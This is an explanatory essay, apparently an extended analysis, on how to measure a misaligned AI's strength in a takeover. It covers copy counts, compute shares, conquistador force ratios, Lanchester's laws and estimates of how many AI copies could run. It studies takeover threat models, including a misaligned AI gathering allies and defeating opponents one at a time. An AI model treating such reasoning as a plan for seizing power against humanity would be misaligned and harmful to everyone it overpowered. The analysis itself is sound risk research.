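# What Counts as Army Size for a Misaligned AI: Copies, Compute, Cognition or Machines

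## Why ask what an AI has in place of soldiers?

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, would gain control of the world's future against humanity's will. This has never happened, so people debating whether it could look for historical cases in which a small group overpowered a much larger one. They often cite Francisco Pizarro, who captured the ruler of the Inca empire with 168 men. Writers usually express the lesson of such cases as a force ratio, one side's strength divided by the other's, and for past wars they measure strength in soldiers.

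An AI has no soldiers, so anyone who claims it would face odds as bad as Pizarro's has to count something else. There are four obvious candidates: the number of running copies of the AI, its share of the world's computing capacity, its share of the thinking that the economy runs on, and the machines it can move in the physical world. How outnumbered the same AI appears can vary greatly depending on which of these is counted.

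### Copies, chips and tokens

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, begin their list with the danger from such systems. They expect people to build "agents", systems that pursue goals on their own, and to fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. People already lose to the best AI systems at games, and they might lose to AI in the real world too if it became as capable there. Misalignment describes only a system's goals. A chess program with terrible goals can still only play chess, so how strong a misaligned AI would be is a separate question.

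An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers. The developer sets these numbers by training, in which the model processes huge amounts of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Running the finished model to produce output is a separate process called inference. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once (many writers call them "instances"), each in its own session and working on its own task. Copies of one model start with the same skills and differ only in what they have read and written since.

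The comparison with an army is weaker when it comes to adding numbers. A general who wants ten thousand more soldiers has to find them, feed them and drill them for months. Someone running an AI model needs only available chips to add copies, and the ten-thousandth starts out as able as the first. Grace (2026), in *AI*, points out that until now people could add strategically relevant agents to the world only by having children, which kept the number from changing very fast.

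Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and processing each one takes a large number of arithmetic operations. Compute is the number of these operations that hardware can perform per second. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert compute to H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that performs about a quadrillion operations per second at the precision common in AI work. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so a developer who has just finished training a model also has the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

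### "More power than the rest of the world combined"

Whether any of this needs careful counting depends on an argument that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has opposed in several essays. In 2020 he wrote that he had heard it from various people, including Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The argument, in his summary, is that to take over the world, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore start with a great deal of power, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, might produce such growth, but only if it happened in one place, and the people he was answering expected it to spread widely.

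If the argument is right, a misaligned AI that starts out in one company's data centre has poor prospects unless it becomes extraordinarily capable. If the argument is wrong, a much less capable AI might succeed.

Kokotajlo's phrasing of the requirement varies. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), an imaginary opponent demands "more innovation power than the rest of the world combined". In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the following year, Kokotajlo described the requirement as more strength than the rest of the world. The 2019 essay includes a small model in which innovation power and strength differ: every project invents things at some rate, keeps some inventions secret, and can use its own secrets plus whatever anyone has made public. The project with the largest stock of secret inventions then has better technology than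 any rival, even though its rivals together invent faster.

Christiano's nearest statement to "more than everyone else combined" is a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7*, a post by Katja Grace (2014) for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought a jump of that size conceivable but unlikely. It would bring the team to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of what the world then produced. Christiano noted in a comment that this would still be a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His figure is therefore well short of everyone else's combined output, and it concerns money and productivity. Replying to Kokotajlo in 2019, he also granted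 that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, but he doubted that a single company would do so.

Grace's published statements differ even more from the summary. In the 2014 post she noted that all the instances of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, yet the AI could still lack what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. This is because different owners might control the instances, which would then not form one "strategic unit". So even a majority of the world's capability may not be enough. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for AI Impacts in 2022, Grace argued that the outcome probably depends on how much cognitive labor the AI systems represent in total. She thought systems slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably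 could not take over, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. She does not put the threshold at half or at any other point in the enormous range between them.

Neither of them commits to the strong version in these texts, though they may well have said something closer to it in conversation. The strong version is still worth examining because it is natural to believe and seems possible to check.

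### Why the claim needs a unit

Kokotajlo's own reply is that takeovers go step by step. In the talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the would-be ruler persuades people to obey, beats rivals one at a time, and brings the allies from each victory into the next fight. He says 98% of Hernán Cortés's army in Mexico consisted of native allies. Whether Cortés refutes the claim depends on who counts as part of his army. The claim is false if only the Spaniards count, because a tiny minority won, but if everyone fighting on his side at the end counts, the stronger side may simply have won. Kokotajlo anticipates this and accepts that one could say the conquistadors were stronger than the regions they conquered, as long as this isn't taken to mean that they needed god-like technology to gain that strength.

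A defender of the claim that the more powerful side wins can always define "power" as whatever enables a side to win. Every winner then had more power by definition, and no war could count as evidence against the claim.

The 2019 essay offers a unit that comes close to this trap. Kokotajlo suggests rating nations at war-making as chess players are rated, with Elo scores. The difference between two scores gives the chance of winning:

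P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is one side's score minus the other's. A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of victory. Kokotajlo puts the Axis powers in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them a 15% chance. He makes clear that these are guesses, and the scale is a convenient way to state them. But chess players earn their scores over hundreds of games, and nobody has fought a misaligned AI. We would have to know roughly how the war would go before we could give the AI a score.

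Statisticians can measure economic output beforehand, and with output as the unit, the claim can be derived. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI does the work, so more output buys more labor, which makes more output. In its simple model, output Y follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times Y, so bigger economies grow faster. A country with 25% of world output, facing a trading bloc with the other 75%, grows at a third of the bloc's rate and falls further behind. A country with more than 50% pulls away, so "more than the rest combined" is a real threshold in this model.

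However, it holds only as far as the equation does. Forethought concedes that output is not one quantity, since an economy needs roads, solar panels, robots and chip-making machines, and no country makes all of them. Copying also helps countries that are behind to catch up. Forethought also notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output without ruling the world, which fits Grace's point about strategic units. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, does not use a single threshold. His model tracks separate gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware, and lasting dominance comes from the way these gaps reinforce one another. Both studies are about countries, and Sytsma's leaves out loss of control over AI, so neither applies directly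 to a misaligned AI.

Even where output is the right unit, half of the world's output need not be the right amount. A commenter on Grace's post, diegocaleiro, objected to Christiano that a small, well-chosen part of the economy might be enough, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano described how the relevant unit could change. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company that had owned 0.01% of everything might turn out to hold 90% of what now mattered.

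The size of an AI's army can vary enormously depending on what we count. Suppose a misaligned AI runs 50 million copies on a fifth of the world's AI chips and controls no robots, vehicles or weapons. People outnumber its copies by about 160 to 1, but the rest of the world has only four times as much AI compute. The copies never sleep and may work faster than people do, so the AI's share of the world's thinking could be far larger than its share of the headcount. It has no army at all if we count machines. We therefore have to choose a measure before we can ask whether this AI is stronger or weaker than Pizarro was.

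### The four candidates

The number of copies is the closest thing to a head count. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* relies on it to describe hundreds of millions of AIs turning on their employers. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* objects that this description leaves out the likely geopolitical setting. Counting copies also ignores that one model may be quicker or cleverer than another.

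One advantage of measuring the share of the world's compute that an AI controls, in H100-equivalents, is that chips are physical objects that somebody made, sold and installed. This share limits how many copies can run and how fast, but it doesn't measure how well the software uses the chips.

Productive cognition is the mental work that the economy uses and pays for, whether people or AI systems do it. It is close to what Grace calls cognitive labor, and it lets us measure humans and AI on the same scale. Grace distinguishes the amount of this labor from who controls it, and control matters at least as much for a takeover. An AI that does half the world's thinking on its owners' instructions does not necessarily control that thinking.

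An actuator is a machine that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a robot, a drone, a vehicle or a valve. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that once human-level AI exists in data centres, the main bottleneck on real-world influence is physical embodiment and infrastructure. Counting actuators is a way to measure that bottleneck. The count leaves out people who act on an AI's behalf, which is a weakness because Cortés depended heavily on his allies.

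### What a good measure has to do

We should be able to count whatever an AI has in place of soldiers before the conflict, or at least estimate it without relying on a guess about the outcome. Chips meet this requirement fairly well, at least as long as their owners don't hide them, but Elo scores for an AI do not.

The measure also has to apply to both sides, since a ratio of AI copies to human soldiers would compare different units. The human side will also have AI of its own. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that somewhat weaker AI will arrive before the strongest kind and will already bring military capabilities almost as great. If so, the human side's total has to include a large number of AI systems working for people. AI Impacts makes a similar point about skill, arguing that an advanced AI should be compared with a human who has the best available tools.

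It also matters whether doubling the quantity being counted roughly doubles strength. If it doesn't, a ratio of 1 to 100 may mean one thing for a force of a hundred and another for a force of a million. Most kinds of work have a parallelization limit, a point beyond which extra workers add little because some steps must follow others or people duplicate each other's efforts. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, and ten million people would presumably not have finished it in a fortnight. Copies of an AI may coordinate better than people do, but some steps will still have to wait for others.

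Last, the measure should predict who wins. A quantity can be easy to count, common to both sides and proportional, and still have little to do with victory. This is the hardest test to apply to an AI, because there are no past takeovers to check against, whereas soldier counts can be checked against centuries of battles.

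## What did soldier counts measure, and how well did they predict the winner?

Kokotajlo argues from three early sixteenth-century campaigns that a conqueror need not outmatch the rest of the world. He gives their numbers in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), where he warns that he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail.

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million inhabitants, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city and took the emperor hostage. He then fought a Spanish force twice the size of his own, sent by the governor of Cuba to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 for the final siege. By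 Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztec one and was going through a civil war and an epidemic. He got close to the emperor by promising peace, then ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him hostage. The Inca forces nearby backed away, probably in part because they feared for the emperor's life. The Spaniards then governed through puppet rulers while putting down rebellions, and did not gain full control until 1572.

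Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents usually outnumbered him, and in several battles they also had more cannons. But ports are easier to take and hold than whole empires, and he had better ships, which a count of soldiers leaves out.

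### One siege, several ratios

Depending on whom we count, Kokotajlo's figures give at least four force ratios for the conquest of Mexico alone.

| One side | The other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés's 500 men in 1519 | Everyone in the Aztec empire | About 1 to 10,000 |
| Cortés's 500 men in 1519 | The troops of Tenochtitlan | About 1 to 1,000 |
| The 1,000 Spaniards at the siege | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors | 1 to 80, up to 1 to 300 |
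| The Spaniards and their allies at the siege | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors | Between 1 to 3.7 and 2.5 to 1 |

The last two rows describe the same siege. If we take the middle of each range, the Spaniards faced odds of 190 to 1, while the army they belonged to faced odds of about 1.35 to 1. The ratio between these figures equals the size of the attacking army divided by the number of Spaniards in it, so it doesn't depend on how many Aztecs there were. It is somewhere between 81 and 201.

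Matthew Restall, a historian of colonial Latin America, supports the higher part of that range. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, he writes that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the rest were Nahuas, as the Aztecs were, and many had been subjects of the empire. If "Aztec" covers anyone from the three city-states that ran the empire, a significant share of the attackers were Aztecs.

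The army also changed size during the siege. At the end of June the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the company at that point, whom they executed. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home and came back in July, when the defenders were retreating. A count of the Spaniards would show a loss of about a tenth in those weeks, but the whole army may have shrunk by a much larger fraction and then recovered.

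Restall also doubts that the victory was as astonishing as tradition holds. The veterans who first described it were promoting themselves and had reason to exaggerate the odds, and royal chroniclers then embellished their accounts. The city's surrender also did not put the Spaniards in charge of Mexico. Restall dates the conquest from 1517 to 1547, and native fighters on the Spanish side outnumbered the Spaniards in the later campaigns too.

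For Pizarro, it is even harder to decide whom to count as the opposing side in the ratio. Kokotajlo gives no figure for the Inca army. One could count the retinue that Pizarro attacked, the soldiers nearby who held back, or the whole empire, most of whose people were hundreds of miles away and had no chance to fight him.

Kokotajlo has tried to put a number on how surprising these victories were. In the discussion after his 2020 talk, he wrote that if he had seen only a list of the conquistadors' assets and their opponents' technology, he would have expected them to beat a force about ten times their size. In reality they defeated empires about 10,000 times their size. For Cortés, that ratio holds only if his 500 soldiers are compared with some five million people, children included. A commenter raised the deeper problem that if each victory brings in fighters for the next one, a small advantage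 can be enough to conquer the whole territory, however large it is. The ratio would then depend mostly on the size of the empire, and an empire ten times larger would have given a ratio of about 100,000 for the same men.

### The objection from disease

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. People there had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett compared the Americas with Africa, where people did have immunity to these diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

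Kokotajlo replied that no epidemic had helped Afonso, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and allied with the city of Tlaxcala. Most of the fighters on both sides were native, so the disease killed Cortés's allies too. He added that even if disease had taken away 90% of an empire's strength, a force that had seemed to beat odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have beaten odds of 1,000 to 1.

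Barnett objected that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because the chain of command collapses and hardly anything works as it did before. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time was closer to half, but he added a caveat to his essay limiting its lesson to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

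His point about the allies holds for the ratio of the two armies, since an epidemic that kills the same fraction of both leaves the ratio unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the disease favored neither side. The defenders of Tenochtitlan faced smallpox and starvation together, trapped on an island, while their enemies could go home and come back. The two men's underlying disagreement is about whether an army's strength falls in proportion to its numbers, which neither of them measured.

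### What comes with one soldier

Each soldier brings a body that can hold ground and carry loads, a mind that can notice things and make decisions, a weapon, a loyalty to one side, and a need for food. In most armies these come in fairly fixed proportions, with one mind and roughly one weapon per body, so a general who knows how many soldiers he has also knows roughly how much he has of each.

This is why such a crude number can predict the winner well when the armies are of the same kind. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who studied the European battles of his time and before, concluded that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy with twice his numbers. The soldiers on either side of those battles had similar weapons and training. Spaniards and Aztecs had different weapons and training, so one Spaniard and one Aztec warrior counted equally in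 the totals but contributed quite differently to their armies' strength.

Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. If he is right, soldiers and weapons explain only part of the conquest. He attributes much of the rest to experience in strategy and diplomacy, though he admits this is a guess.

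Loyalty could change faster than anything else a soldier brought to an army. The Spaniards who came to arrest Cortés became his soldiers after losing one battle, with the same bodies, skills and weapons as before. The allies who left in June 1521 took their skills and weapons with them, and a headcount taken a week earlier would not have shown that they were about to leave.

Because soldiers need food, part of an army has to look after the rest. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) compares the two sides in the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. The Allies had about 0.8 support soldiers for every soldier who fought, and the Germans had about 0.5. Roughly 560 of every 1,000 Allied soldiers therefore fought, compared with 670 of every 1,000 Germans. In MacKay's model, support makes the fighters more effective, and Allied and German armies of the same total size would have been about equally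 strong, so counting only the fighters would have missed what the support soldiers contributed.

Unlike a soldier, a running copy of an AI supplies a mind of some kind, but its bodies, weapons and electricity have to come from somewhere else.

### Lanchester's laws

An army twice the size of another is not necessarily twice as strong, even when all soldiers are alike. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how strength depends on numbers in two idealized kinds of battle, and the Russian officer M. Osipov independently reached similar equations. For a red army fighting a green one, R and G are the numbers of soldiers still fighting at a given moment, and r and g are the effectiveness of one red and one green soldier, measured as the number of enemies that soldier can put out of action per unit of time.

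Take first a fight with spears in a narrow pass. Only the front ranks can reach each other, so the same number of soldiers, w, fights on each side however many wait behind them. The rates at which the armies shrink are

dR/dt = −gw and dG/dt = −rw

Dividing one equation by the other removes both time and w, and leaves dR/dG = g/r. This can be rearranged as r dR = g dG, and integrating gives

rR − gG = constant

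This is Lanchester's linear law. Because the quantity on the left never changes during the battle, its sign at the start determines the winner. If it is positive, green must run out of soldiers first. An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times its numbers. The same law holds when artillery fires blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding. Each side's losses then depend on how many guns are firing and how many targets there are, so both rates contain the product RG, which cancels in the division just as w did.

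With rifles in open country, every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each side's losses now depend only on how many opponents are shooting:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Division gives dR/dG = gG/(rR), or rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides leads to the square law:

rR² − gG² = constant

Under the square law, an army's strength is its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of their number. An extra soldier helps twice, by shooting and by giving the enemy another target to spread its fire over. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a modest number of additional soldiers can make up for poor skill under the square law, but not under the linear law.

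Suppose 100 green soldiers, each with effectiveness g, face 1,000 red soldiers, each with effectiveness 1. Under the linear law, red's strength is 1,000 and green's is 100g, so green soldiers must be 10 times as effective as red ones for the sides to be equal. Under the square law, red's strength is 1,000,000 and green's is 10,000g, so green soldiers must be 100 times as effective. Equal strength brings only a draw. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that when strengths under the square law are exactly equal, both armies dwindle towards nothing and neither wins.

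The choice of law matters more as the ratio grows. If the Spaniards had fought alone at Tenochtitlan, the middle figures imply that each would have had to be worth 190 Aztec warriors under the linear law and 36,100 under the square law. With their allies included, the army needed an advantage per fighter of about 1.35 under the linear law or 1.8 under the square law. Either advantage is believable for an army with some steel, horses and cannons, but 36,100 is not.

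Kokotajlo divided an empire's strength by ten because it had lost 90% of its people to disease, which amounts to assuming the linear law. Under the square law, the same loss removes 99% of an army's strength. That is closer to what Barnett had in mind, although he was thinking of broken chains of command, whereas the square law assumes aimed fire.

Under the square law, an army is much stronger if it fights all at once. In MacKay's example, a red army is twice as large as a green one whose soldiers are three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, so red wins. But if green can fight the two halves of the red army one after the other, it destroys both and still has nearly 60% of its soldiers. Splitting an army into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. A force outnumbered ten to one that can fight its enemies in ten successive groups therefore needs soldiers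 only 10 times as effective as theirs, rather than 100 times. This gives some mathematical support to Kokotajlo's view that conquerors win by beating their rivals one at a time.

MacKay also considers a small, highly effective force surrounded by a huge one. At first the small force finds targets everywhere, while most of its enemies cannot reach it. The early part of such a battle can follow the linear law even though both sides aim their fire. The small force may still lose later, when the enemy's greater numbers start to matter.

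### What counts as one unit

MacKay shows that the square law predicts the same winner whether an army is counted as 1,000 soldiers or as 100 squads. Suppose green counts squads of ten instead of soldiers. Its numbers fall by a factor of 10, so their square falls by a factor of 100, but each squad is 10 times as effective as one soldier. Green's strength therefore falls to a tenth of what it was. A red soldier now takes ten times as long to destroy one green unit, so red's strength also falls to a tenth, and the same side wins.

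Mixing effectiveness into the headcount gives the wrong strength. According to MacKay, some military courses have taught people to weight powerful units and then add them to the headcount. If a tank is worth 30 soldiers, 1,000 troops and 20 tanks become 1,600 units. But only 1,020 units are on the field, with an average effectiveness of 1,600/1,020, or about 1.57. Their strength under the square law is 1.57 × 1,020², or about 1.63 million. Squaring 1,600 gives 2.56 million, which is 57% too high. It would be easy to make the same mistake with an AI copy rated as worth 30 people.

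### How the laws fare against real battles

The best-known success for the square law is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where American forces took the island from its Japanese garrison. In 1954, J. H. Engel found that the law matched daily records of American troop strength well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a more recent calculation in which the square law explains 99% of the variation in the data, compared with 90% for the linear law and 94% for a third version based on logarithms. But the records cover only one army over 36 days, and several different equations can fit one army's gradual losses, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the square law than it first appears.

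The basic laws did not fit the Battle of Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. Researchers tried fitting them to about two weeks of daily casualties, then divided the battle into phases and gave different weights to different kinds of forces, but found no statistically significant relationship.

MacKay thinks the poor fit is to be expected. The equations describe continuous slaughter in which everyone takes part without manoeuvring, and good daily records are hard to keep in such conditions. The good records that exist are more likely to cover a string of separate small fights. The equations also leave no room for luck. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that, under them, the side with the greater initial strength always wins.

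One way to rescue the approach is to fit the exponents to the data. The analyst Jerome Bracken proposed that an army's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to some power p and on its own numbers raised to some power q. Fighting strength is then effectiveness times numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. Aimed fire, with p = 1 and q = 0, gives the square law. MacKay reports that researchers have found that the best-fitting values vary enormously between battles, which makes the formula of little use for predicting the next one. D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, so that strength grows as numbers raised to the power 0.7. A side outnumbered ten to one would then need to be only 5 times as effective to match its enemy, rather than 10 or 100 times as under Lanchester's own laws.

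Hartley's result is odd because it implies that a larger army suffers more casualties simply for being larger. Other data show the same pattern. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites a formula from historical land battles in which the attacker's casualties rise with the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. Attackers with three times the defenders' numbers would lose about 2.1 times as many men as attackers with equal numbers. Each attacker would still be safer, since the losses are spread over three times as many people. The square law instead predicts that a bigger attacking army loses fewer men in total because it ends the fight sooner. The difference probably arises because a large army usually cannot bring all its soldiers into action at once, while those crowded behind the front are still good targets.

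### Adding skill to the count

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, tried to include factors besides the number of soldiers. His Quantified Judgment Model, developed in the 1970s, starts with each side's soldiers and weapons, scoring the weapons by how deadly they are. It then multiplies the total by factors for terrain, weather, surprise and whether the army is attacking or defending from prepared positions. The ratio of the two sides' results predicts the winner. When a side did better than the model predicted, Dupuy attributed the difference to the quality of its troops and leaders. In his analysis of Second World War battles, German units came out roughly a fifth more effective than American and British ones.

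This is more realistic than a headcount, but Dupuy's measure of quality comes from the results of battles, so it can help predict the next battle only if both armies have already fought. American analysts later looked for a substitute they could measure in peacetime. They found that in the two world wars an army's relative effectiveness was most closely related to how industrialized its country was, and from this they estimated that American forces were about 1.75 times as effective as Soviet ones. The estimate was never tested, because the two countries never went to war with each other.

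The political scientist Stephen Biddle went further in questioning soldier counts. In *Military Power* (2004), he writes that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real military outcomes. He sorted theories of victory into those that explain it by larger numbers, by better technology, or by force employment, which is the way an army uses what it has (summarized in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?*, 2016).

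Biddle explains victory by force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. He argues that since 1918 armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and defending in depth with reserves behind the front. An army that has mastered these methods can withstand a larger or better-equipped one. He tested this with case studies of three campaigns, statistics from many wars, and a computer simulation of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. In Operation Goodwood, a 1944 offensive in Normandy, the British had a large advantage in tanks and aircraft but failed to break a deep German defence. In March 1918, the Germans broke through a shallow British defence with weapons much like those used during the preceding years of deadlock.

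A 2005 review of *Military Power* says Biddle's theory gives force employment as big a role as the size and technology of the armies. But the Dupuy Institute notes that Biddle himself calls the record of predictions based on force employment "poor" as well. Observers can count tanks before a war more easily than they can judge how well the crews will use them.

The larger side's roughly even record is also weaker evidence against the importance of numbers than it seems, because governments usually avoid wars they expect to lose badly. A country facing a much larger neighbour tends to give way unless it has something to make up for its size, such as mountains, better troops or a powerful ally. The wars that happen therefore include an unusually high share in which the smaller side has an advantage of this kind. If every weak country fought every strong one, the larger side would presumably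 win far more than half the time.

People may also remember the conquistadors who succeeded and forget those who failed. Asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He does not think they weaken his argument, because there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas for them to attack.

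### From armies to whole countries

Scholars who compare countries often use a broader measure, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. CINC averages a country's share of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country with 20% of the world's people, 10% of its city dwellers, 2% of its steel, 2% of its energy use, 15% of its soldiers and 5% of its military spending would score 54/6, or 9%. The six shares have equal weight, so soldiers make up one-sixth of the score, and population counts as much as iron and steel production.

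Michael Beckley, another political scientist, argues that such totals exaggerate the power of large, poor countries. A big population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and governed. The Belfer Center's *International Security Journal Highlights* summarizes his remedy as subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. Beckley approximates this by multiplying GDP, a country's total yearly output, by GDP per head.

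Suppose one country has a billion people and produces $4 trillion a year, while another has 100 million people and produces $2 trillion. Output per head is $4,000 in the first and $20,000 in the second. Beckley's index, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, gives the smaller country two and a half times the power of the larger one. The index equals GDP squared divided by population, so for a given output a larger population lowers the score, whereas it raises a country's score in CINC.

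Beckley tested the index on long rivalries in which a smaller, richer country faced a larger, poorer one, including Britain's with China in the nineteenth century. He also checked how often the higher-scoring side won in two centuries of international disputes and wars, and reran published studies with his index in place of CINC. His index did better than CINC, but the higher-scoring side still lost in a substantial minority of wars.

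His earlier study of 381 battles since 1900 had reached a similar conclusion. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports that income per head was the study's best single predictor of victory. He rejected explanations based on democracy, Western culture or good relations between soldiers and civilians. Rich countries tend to have educated recruits, working equipment and money for training, so income is probably an indirect measure of much of what Dupuy and Biddle were trying to capture.

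These national measures describe what a country could bring to a war, which may be far more than it does bring. *Deficiency of Disparity* criticizes theories built on CINC or GDP for assuming that countries mobilize their whole economies, and for leaving out how ready their forces are and how far away they can fight. Its examples include Russia's defeat by Japan in 1904–05 and the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021. The United States had an economy hundreds of times larger than Afghanistan's but committed a small part of it for twenty years, and the Taliban took Kabul as the last American troops were leaving.

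## How many copies could an AI run?

Counting AI copies has the same problem as comparing the American and Afghan economies, because far more copies could run than would ever take part in a conflict. Most published estimates give the number that could run. Researchers divide a stock of hardware by what one copy needs, and their answers range from about 100,000 to about 2 billion, depending on whose hardware they count, in which year, and how much they think a copy needs.

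### Reusing the training hardware

The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, as long as there were enough of them. He imagined an AI, first built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy, and Karnofsky calculated how many copies the training hardware could run.

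For the quantities, Karnofsky drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing gives

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years of running time. The developer could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and more than 100 times the American armed forces, reserves included. It is also somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

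The result is an amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the hardware must be 3.65 times as fast, so it could run more than a billion copies at once, and they would do as much work in 100 days as the 300 million would in a year.

Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth as much compute as Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate with the same training compute would give 30 million copies. But he notes that using all of her central assumptions would raise his total, presumably because they also include a much larger training run. Those assumptions would also put the AI's arrival further in the future.

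Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation for a model that already existed, OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which would require hardware capable of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹² operations per token, that hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens per second, a deliberately generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks. This gave him 300,000 copies.

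His method has a surprising consequence for larger models. The numbers stored in a model's file are its parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for every token. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of training in seconds, and s the tokens per second allowed to each copy. Then

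copies = (6ND / T) / (2Ns) = 3D / (Ts)

A model's size doesn't affect how many copies its developer can run, because a bigger model takes more compute to run but also needed proportionally more hardware to train. More training text does raise the number. Davidson expected each new generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the last, so he expected OpenAI to be able to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

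Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more aggressive estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He based it on his 2024 observation that GPT-4 cost users less per token than GPT-3 had at its release, and on his view that the cost of running the best models might stay roughly flat while training runs kept growing.

The number of copies depends heavily on which of these assumptions we use. Suppose a developer spends 100 days training a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, several thousand times as many as GPT-4 took. If each copy again runs at 10 tokens per second, the same hardware could run the following numbers of copies.

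| How the running cost per token changes | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | About 10,000 |
| It rises with the square root of training compute, as Davidson assumed | About 28 million |
| It stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | About 2.3 billion |

The lowest figure is hard to defend because it assumes a fixed ratio between the compute used to train a model and the compute needed to run it. Under the formula, this means every future model would have to learn from about 300 billion tokens of text, as GPT-3 did, and developers already use far more. The other two figures still differ by a factor of about 80.

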